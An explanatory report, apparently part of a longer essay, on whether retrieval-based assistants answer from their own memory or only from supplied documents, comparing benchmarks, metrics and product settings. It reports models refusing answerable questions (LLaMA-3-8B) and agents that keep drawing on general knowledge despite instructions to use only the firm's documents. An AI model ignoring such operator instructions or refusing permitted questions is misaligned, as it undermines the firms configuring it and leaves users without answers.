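OpenAI's o3 came fourth of the 15 models on memory and fourteenth on groundedness, while Gemini 2.5 Flash came ninth on memory and second on groundedness. Gemini 3 Pro recalled far more than Gemini 2.5 Pro but did slightly worse at keeping to a document. The leaderboard's headline score averages these two tests with two others, and Gemini 3 Pro leads by almost seven points. A firm that wants an assistant for its own files could easily choose the wrong model if it reads only the headline score.

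The groundedness ranking has its own bias because Gemini 2.5 Flash is both one of the two judges and one of the ranked models. In the first version, models rated their own responses about 3 points higher than other models' responses. Using two judges reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are within a point of one another on groundedness, so a bias of that size could change their order.

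### Accuracy alone

An accuracy score has the opposite fault, because it rewards answers from memory even in tests that are supposed to measure something else. FACTS Search, another part of the same suite, uses questions that should require a web search and grades only the final answer. Its designers say they can't guarantee that the facts are missing from every model's training data, so they instead removed the questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

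A model with a better memory may still know many of the remaining answers. Gemini 3 Pro, which recalled more than twice as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash on FACTS Parametric, had the highest search score, 83.8%, and searched less often than the other top models. It may have relied more on memory than they did, or it may have searched more skilfully. The number of searches isn't enough to tell which, since the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash searched just as little. Finding out would require running every model on the same questions without search.

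Accuracy also doesn't reward a system for abstaining. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about scientific papers and cites passages from them. Adding a check that withheld any answer its cited text didn't support cut accuracy from 90.2% to 53.7% on 41 multiple-choice questions. The benchmark scores a blank the same as a wrong answer, so withholding an unsupported answer could never raise the score, and it lowered the score whenever the answer was right.

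### Accuracy and support as two axes

The obvious fix is to report accuracy and support separately. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on testing applications built on language models, explains that an answer can be correct but ungrounded, or grounded but incorrect. But it defines "grounded" loosely, accepting claims that can be traced to "a verifiable external reference", so "Cincinnati" would count because anyone can look it up. The two measures are distinct only if support means support from the retrieved context.

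Each answer then falls into one of four cells. *PageRecall* reports answers in all four, for both the multiple-choice questions and 26 free-form ones.

| | Multiple choice | Free-form |
|---|---|---|
| Right and supported | 22 | 8 |
| Right but unsupported | 15 | 5 |
| Wrong but supported | 3 | 6 |
| Wrong and unsupported | 1 | 7 |

The samples are small, and an answer counts as supported only if the text it cites supports it, so other parts of the paper may support some of the "unsupported" answers. Some of the right multiple-choice answers may also be lucky guesses. Even so, about two in five of the right answers in each column lacked support, and unsupported multiple-choice answers were right slightly more often than supported ones. Six of the 14 supported free-form answers were wrong.

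Developers need to publish the counts in each cell, because the two averages don't determine them. On the multiple-choice questions, 37 of 41 answers were right and 25 of 41 had support, so anywhere from 12 to 16 answers could have been right but unsupported. Accuracy and support also have to be scored on the same thing. Accuracy concerns the answer to the question, so the support score should too, with any side remarks counted separately. The *Jaws* answer then counts as right but unsupported, which a score of 0.5 doesn't show.

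Abstentions need to be counted separately and split by whether the context was sufficient. Otherwise, a system that declines to answer the question about leave looks no better than one that invents 25 days. *PageRecall* points out that reporting the cells doesn't by itself give a system a reason to abstain. Someone still has to decide how much each cell is worth, and the value of the "right but unsupported" cell would depend on which of the three views they hold.

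Defenders of memory would give full credit to right but unsupported answers. They would also compare the number of these answers with the number of wrong and unsupported ones to decide when memory is worth using. In the multiple-choice test, unsupported answers were right 15 times and wrong once, so they would be worth giving even if a mistake did up to 15 times as much harm as a right answer did good. In the free-form test, they were right five times and wrong seven times, so withholding them would be better even if a mistake did only as much harm as a right answer did good.

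Defenders of strict grounding would count the right but unsupported cell as failures, so the multiple-choice system would score 22 of 41 instead of 37. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* takes this position by penalizing right and wrong answers equally when the question is outside the documents. Strict grounders would still have a use for the separate cell. If an unsupported answer is right, supporting text probably exists somewhere, so these are good cases for finding out why the search missed it.

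Supporters of disclosure would divide the right but unsupported answers by whether each included a notice that the context didn't support it. If ten of the 15 had included one, these supporters would accept 32 of the 41 answers. None of the metrics compared here records whether an answer has such a notice, so someone would have to add a check. The judge that marks each claim as supported or unsupported could do most of this check by comparing its verdicts with any notice in the answer.

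## How deployed assistants are set to use or exclude memory

The builder of an assistant must decide what it does when the retrieved documents lack the answer, for example when the *Jaws* page doesn't give the birthplace the user asked for. The builder can tell the model to use only the documents, add a check on the evidence before the model answers, or add a check on the answer before the user sees it. The builder can also let the model use its own knowledge, either labeled as such or without restriction. Products combine these methods, and some of their settings do less than their names suggest.

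### Telling the model to use only the documents

The simplest method is to put an instruction in the prompt. Azure OpenAI On Your Data, a Microsoft service that connects OpenAI's models to a firm's files, has a setting called "Limit responses to your data", which is on by default as of May 2026. When it is off, the model adds its own knowledge to what is in the documents. When it is on, Microsoft says, the model "attempts to only rely on your documents". The setting doesn't guarantee this, because the service works by sending the model instructions, and Microsoft warns that instructions a firm adds are "only guidance".

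For firms that want stricter behaviour, Microsoft suggests repeating the rule. Its sample text begins "Please answer using retrieved documents only, and without using your knowledge" and includes a requirement to cite a source for every claim. But if the documents can't answer the question, the sample instructs the model to explain why they are relevant. A model given the *Jaws* page would have to explain why the page is relevant, when the user needs to know that the birthplace is missing. Microsoft is retiring the service, which runs only on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, so this default now matters mostly to firms that already use it.

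Some users have found that such instructions fail. Ashiq (2024), in *Filtering Response from Azure Open AI Own Data*, turned the Azure switch on and still got some answers from outside the data. At an online event in January 2025, makers of SharePoint agents, which answer from a firm's shared files, were advised to add a rule against using general knowledge to the agent's instructions. One participant tried this during the event and reported that the agent still used its own knowledge, according to Microsoft's event page (2025). These anecdotes show that the failure happens but not how often.

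Firms can also build agents for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, by writing a settings file. If the maker sets "discourage_model_knowledge" to true in that file, Microsoft says the agent "doesn't use model knowledge when generating responses". The setting probably only discourages this, as its name suggests, because it works by adding instructions to the prompt. As of June 2026 the default is false, so these agents may answer from memory unless the maker intervenes.

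NotebookLM, Google's research assistant, lets the user decide whether answers go beyond the sources provided. In June 2024 Google wrote that "chat responses only use data from your sources, unless you explicitly ask" for something else. Google's *Frequently asked questions* (May 2026) states that the sources are always used, which is a weaker claim because a model can use them and still add to them. NotebookLM can now also suggest new sources through Google Search, and the user decides which to add (Menon, *Google updates NotebookLM with smarter research tools*, 2026). A user with only the *Jaws* page could therefore fill the gap by adding a biography of Spielberg, as a defender of strict grounding would want.

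How well a document-only instruction works depends heavily on the text that comes with it. In the tests described earlier, models mostly followed the instruction when a notice explicitly stated that no facts were available, but Google's product answered nearly every canary question despite an instruction to decline.

Models also abstain less often when they are given documents. Joren and colleagues told models to use only the search results, yet abstentions fell from 84.1% without documents to 52% with them for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o's rate barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is good, since documents let a model answer questions it couldn't answer before. But Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without context and to 66.1% when the context was insufficient. The questions with insufficient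 context may be harder, but that is unlikely to explain a 56-point gap.

The opposite failure is refusing questions that the documents do answer. In Song and colleagues' tests, LLaMA-3-8B refused nearly all of these when prompted with two worked examples, and still refused at least 12% of them after training. A small model from 2024 is a poor guide to current products, but the results show that a firm has to count both kinds of error, because an assistant that refuses everything would pass any test made up only of unanswerable questions.

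### Checking the evidence first

Rashtchian and Juan recommend adding a sufficiency check before the model writes anything. A rating model reads the question and the retrieved text, and if it rates the text insufficient, the system can search again or abstain.

The 115 hand-labelled pairs included 53 with insufficient context. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrongly rated about four of these as sufficient, and FLAMe, a smaller model, about 10. Rashtchian told VentureBeat that a live system would do better with a simple rule or a smaller model, because a large rater adds cost and delay. A deployed check is therefore likely to make errors more like FLAMe's than Gemini's, although small models have improved since that test.

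Abstaining whenever the check fails also loses correct answers the model would have given from memory, so Joren and colleagues combine the check with the model's confidence in selective generation. Even a perfect check would miss out-of-date documents. Rashtchian gives the example of a customer who asks for a discount when the retrieved page describes a promotion from a few months ago. He says the model should reply that it isn't sure, but the page could easily count as sufficient context, so the firm would also have to check the page's date.

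Azure's service has a cruder filter called strictness, which runs from 1 to 5 and defaults to 3. Microsoft says it drops documents that don't resemble the question closely enough, before the model sees them. A Microsoft moderator suggested raising it when Ashiq complained about outside answers. This might help, since models abstain more readily when they have no partly relevant pages to work from. But the filter only measures resemblance. The *Jaws* page closely resembles a question about the director of *Jaws* and would probably survive the highest setting, while a biography of Spielberg that doesn't list his films might not. Microsoft advises lowering the setting if the chatbot leaves out relevant information.

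Rashtchian advises firms to begin offline by collecting 500 to 1,000 typical questions, with the text that their search returns for each, and having a rater label whether that text is sufficient. If less than 80–90% of the contexts are sufficient, the search or the documents can probably be improved a lot. The next step is to examine the answers on sufficient and insufficient contexts separately. This takes little effort, and a firm can learn from it how often the choice about memory will matter.

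### Blocking answers afterwards

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building chat agents, has a setting called "Allow ungrounded responses". According to Microsoft's *Knowledge sources summary* (April 2026), turning it off blocks any response the agent gives without using a knowledge source or tool in that turn, and the user gets a fallback reply instead.

The rule checks only whether the agent searched, not what it found. If an employee asks how much leave they get and the search returns only the page on how to request it, the agent can still answer "25 days" from memory and pass. Microsoft acknowledges that turning the setting off "doesn't guarantee that the agent never uses general knowledge".

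The same rule can block answers that the documents support. In Microsoft's example, a customer asks about returns, and the agent retrieves a policy that allows returns within 30 days for all items, including sale items. The customer then asks whether the policy applies to sale items. The answer is already in the conversation, so the agent may reply without searching again, in which case the system blocks the reply.

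In a version of another help page from nine days earlier, Microsoft called the setting "Use general knowledge" and told makers to turn it off if they wanted an agent grounded only in their own sources, but turning it off does not guarantee that. In a support article about an agent that kept mixing in learned knowledge after the customer had turned the setting off, Microsoft suggested that the setting might not be working as intended, though going by the April explanation, it may have been working as designed.

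Amazon Bedrock, a service for running language models from Amazon's cloud business AWS, can check a model's response against a source text. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* (2026), the developer supplies the source text, the question and the response. The check scores how well the response is grounded in the source and how relevant it is to the question. The developer sets a minimum for each score, between 0 and 0.99, and can either block responses that fall below either minimum or let them through with a report.

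AWS's check counts any new information as ungrounded, so "Cincinnati" should score low even though it is true. In one of AWS's examples, a bank's page gives 23.99% as the charge for paying a credit card late. When a user asks about the card's transaction charge and the model answers 23.99%, the check should flag the answer as relevant but ungrounded. Copilot Studio's rule would allow the same answer, as long as the agent had searched.

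The check has two tiers. Classic, the default, lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. Standard allows for reasoning and conversation. The same response can score differently in each tier, so AWS advises developers to retest their thresholds after switching. Updating a Standard guardrail without naming the tier resets it to Classic, and answers that used to pass may then be blocked.

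The relevance score may also penalise honest abstentions. A response such as "The page doesn't give his birthplace" is true and useful, but it doesn't answer the question, so a system with a high relevance threshold could replace it with a less informative stock message.

Every such check makes mistakes, and even a small error rate on grounded answers can block many of them. AWS's rates may be quite different, but GPT-4o as a judge for FACTS Grounding passed 32% of ungrounded responses and failed 17% of grounded ones. Suppose that 900 of an assistant's 1,000 answers are grounded. At those rates, a check would block 153 grounded answers and 68 ungrounded ones, so about 69% of the blocked answers would be grounded. It would let the other 32 ungrounded answers through. Even when a check correctly finds that an answer is unsupported, the answer it blocks may be true, as was usually the case on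 *PageRecall*'s multiple-choice questions.

### Labels and unrestricted use

Microsoft's products offer two kinds of notice, but neither identifies facts recalled from the model's memory. In Copilot Studio, a maker can mark a trusted source as official, and answers that use it begin with a distinctive label. This feature doesn't work with generative orchestration, which the "Allow ungrounded responses" setting requires, so an agent can't use both. A Microsoft 365 Copilot agent can show a disclaimer of up to 500 characters at the start of a conversation, but it would apply to everything the agent writes.

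In NotebookLM, a missing citation doesn't reliably show that an answer came from the model's memory. When a source is very short, the assistant refers to the whole document without citing a passage. In 2024, Google described a citation as text that NotebookLM "used" to build the response, but a reader can't verify that by opening the passage.

Developers can build a better label themselves. With Bedrock's check set to report instead of block, they could show a low-scoring answer with a note that the documents don't support it. Alternatively, they could ask the model to answer from the documents and, if it declines, ask again without them and show the second answer under the heading "From general knowledge". This takes a second call to the model, but the label is certainly true because the model had no documents when it gave that answer. However, the model also loses the partial evidence.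 On the *Jaws* question, it would have to recall the director as well as his birthplace, unless the developer passed along the name from the first reply.

When makers leave general knowledge on in Copilot Studio, the agent draws on both its configured sources and the model's knowledge, according to Microsoft. It also answers questions unrelated to its purpose, and Microsoft wrote a support article for customers who wondered why their fallback reply never appeared. General knowledge seems to be on by default, since learners in Microsoft's training exercise *Generative Answers* start by turning it off in a window titled "Disabling the default AI knowledge".

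CustomGPT.ai, which employs the researchers who ran the canary study, seems to take the opposite approach. In *Enable agent to use general LLM knowledge*, the company explains how to select "My Data + General LLM Knowledge" and warns that this "significantly increases chances of hallucination". If the study used the narrower setting, that could partly explain why CustomGPT.ai's product declined most often without an explicit instruction.

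| Product | Setting | Default | What the strict option does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI On Your Data (May 2026) | Limit responses to your data | On | Instructs the model |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot agents (June 2026) | discourage_model_knowledge | Off | Instructs the model |
| Copilot Studio (April 2026) | Allow ungrounded responses | Apparently on | Blocks replies given without a search or tool |
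| Amazon Bedrock (2026) | Contextual grounding check | Off until the developer adds it | Blocks or reports low-scoring answers |
| CustomGPT.ai (March 2026) | General LLM knowledge | Apparently off | Keeps the agent to the firm's data |

A firm that put the same handbook into two Microsoft products and kept the default settings could therefore get one assistant that tries to answer only from the handbook and another that doesn't.

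### A company policy desk

Suppose a firm sets up an assistant to answer staff questions from its handbook. The model's memory may hold employment law, common practice among employers and perhaps an old public copy of the handbook. It can't hold this year's leave allowance if the firm has never published it. A wrong number could force an employee to cancel a holiday, while a refusal means they have to email the personnel department. If a mistake is four times as bad as a right answer is good, the break-even rule requires an 80% chance of being right, and a guess of "25 days" is far less likely than that to be right.

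All three views therefore have the assistant give no number for the allowance. They differ when the handbook gives only "the statutory minimum". A defender of memory would let the assistant add the 28 days, while a defender of strict grounding would have it quote the phrase and ask the firm to add an official page on leave to the files. Under the disclosure view, the assistant would quote the handbook and then give the 28 days as general knowledge. Disclosure seems better here than silent use of memory, because the figure depends on where the employee works and how many days, and the label makes clear that the handbook didn't settle it, though adding the official page would be better still.

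In Copilot Studio, a strict desk would need to do more than turn off "Allow ungrounded responses", because the answer "25 days" can still get through. The firm should also turn off the separate web search setting, which searches all the public sites that Bing indexes and could return another employer's policy. It would then need to check that the sources support the answer.

Microsoft 365 Copilot offers a simpler remedy for common questions. A firm can write up to 300 fixed question-and-answer pairs, and the agent returns the firm's wording when a user's question is similar enough to one of them. An entry for annual leave supplies the missing evidence, so nobody has to decide whether to trust the model's memory. But if the similarity threshold is too low, a question about parental leave might get the annual leave answer.

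### A general search assistant

A public search assistant gets questions on almost anything. The model's memory covers many settled, well-known facts but is weaker on obscure or recent ones. Most mistakes do little harm, and the user can often look the answer up elsewhere.

An invented example shows why one setting for every question works badly. Suppose the search fails on 100 questions. Sixty are about well-known facts, which the model gets right 95% of the time, and 40 are about obscure ones, which it gets right 30% of the time. If it answers everything, it gets 69 right and 31 wrong. If each right answer earns one point and each mistake loses one, it scores 38. If each mistake loses four points instead, it scores −55. A system that answered only the well-known questions would get 57 right and 3 wrong, scoring 54 with the lower penalty and 45 with the higher one. Refusing all 100 would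 score 0 either way.

A defender of memory would let the assistant use general knowledge above a confidence threshold, but not for facts that change, such as prices and office-holders. Rashtchian similarly calls retrieval an "augmentation" of the model's knowledge and expects the model to fill in gaps. A defender of strict grounding would have the assistant search again for "Steven Spielberg birthplace" and say that it found nothing only if the second search failed, which is a good policy on the open web. Under the disclosure view, the assistant would answer "Cincinnati" at once and add that the retrieved page doesn't say so.

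The strict and disclosure settings work well together here. The assistant can search again first and give a labelled answer from memory only if that search fails. But it would then be using memory for obscure questions, where memory is least reliable, so the confidence threshold is still needed.

### A clinical reference tool

Suppose a hospital gives its doctors a tool that answers from drug references and treatment guidelines. The model's memory probably covers standard doses and well-known drug interactions, because many texts repeat them. It is less likely to cover rare drugs, the hospital's own rules, or guideline changes made after the model was trained, and a wrong dose can injure a patient.

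If a mistake is 99 times as bad as a right answer is good, memory must be right at least 99% of the time to be worth using. A model that is right exactly 99% of the time gets n answers in a row right with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. The hospital would therefore need 299 correct answers without a mistake to claim at least 99% accuracy with the usual 95% confidence, compared with 14 to claim at least 80%. It would need a separate test for each type of question, since accuracy on common doses is weak evidence of accuracy on rare interactions. Joren and colleagues suggest that medical systems could use their method with a strict threshold, but a hospital that couldn't verify the threshold would end up close to strict grounding.

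Strict grounding might also block correct answers. Suppose a reference gives a dose of 15 mg per kilogram and a doctor asks about a patient who weighs 60 kg. The answer, 900 mg, follows from the reference and the question, but Bedrock's Classic tier lowers the score for reasonable inferences and might block it. A clinical tool needs a check that accepts arithmetic, and it should display the passage so that the doctor can redo the calculation. When the references lack the answer, the tool should show what is missing and suggest whom to ask, because the doctor still has to treat the patient.

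Under the disclosure view, the tool could add a recalled dose marked as general knowledge, but a hurried doctor might act on the number without reading the label. It would be safer to hide the recalled dose until the doctor asked for it. None of the labelling experiments described earlier involved clinicians, so the strict setting seems the best of the three for doses until there is evidence on how doctors treat such labels.

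A hospital assistant that may state only what its documents support should still be allowed to use memory to raise a warning or hold back an answer, but never to supply a dose. Suppose the references are two years old, and the model learned in training that the regulator has since withdrawn the drug. Without this exception, the assistant would give the old dose without comment. A false warning would take the doctor a few minutes to check, while a false dose could harm the patient.
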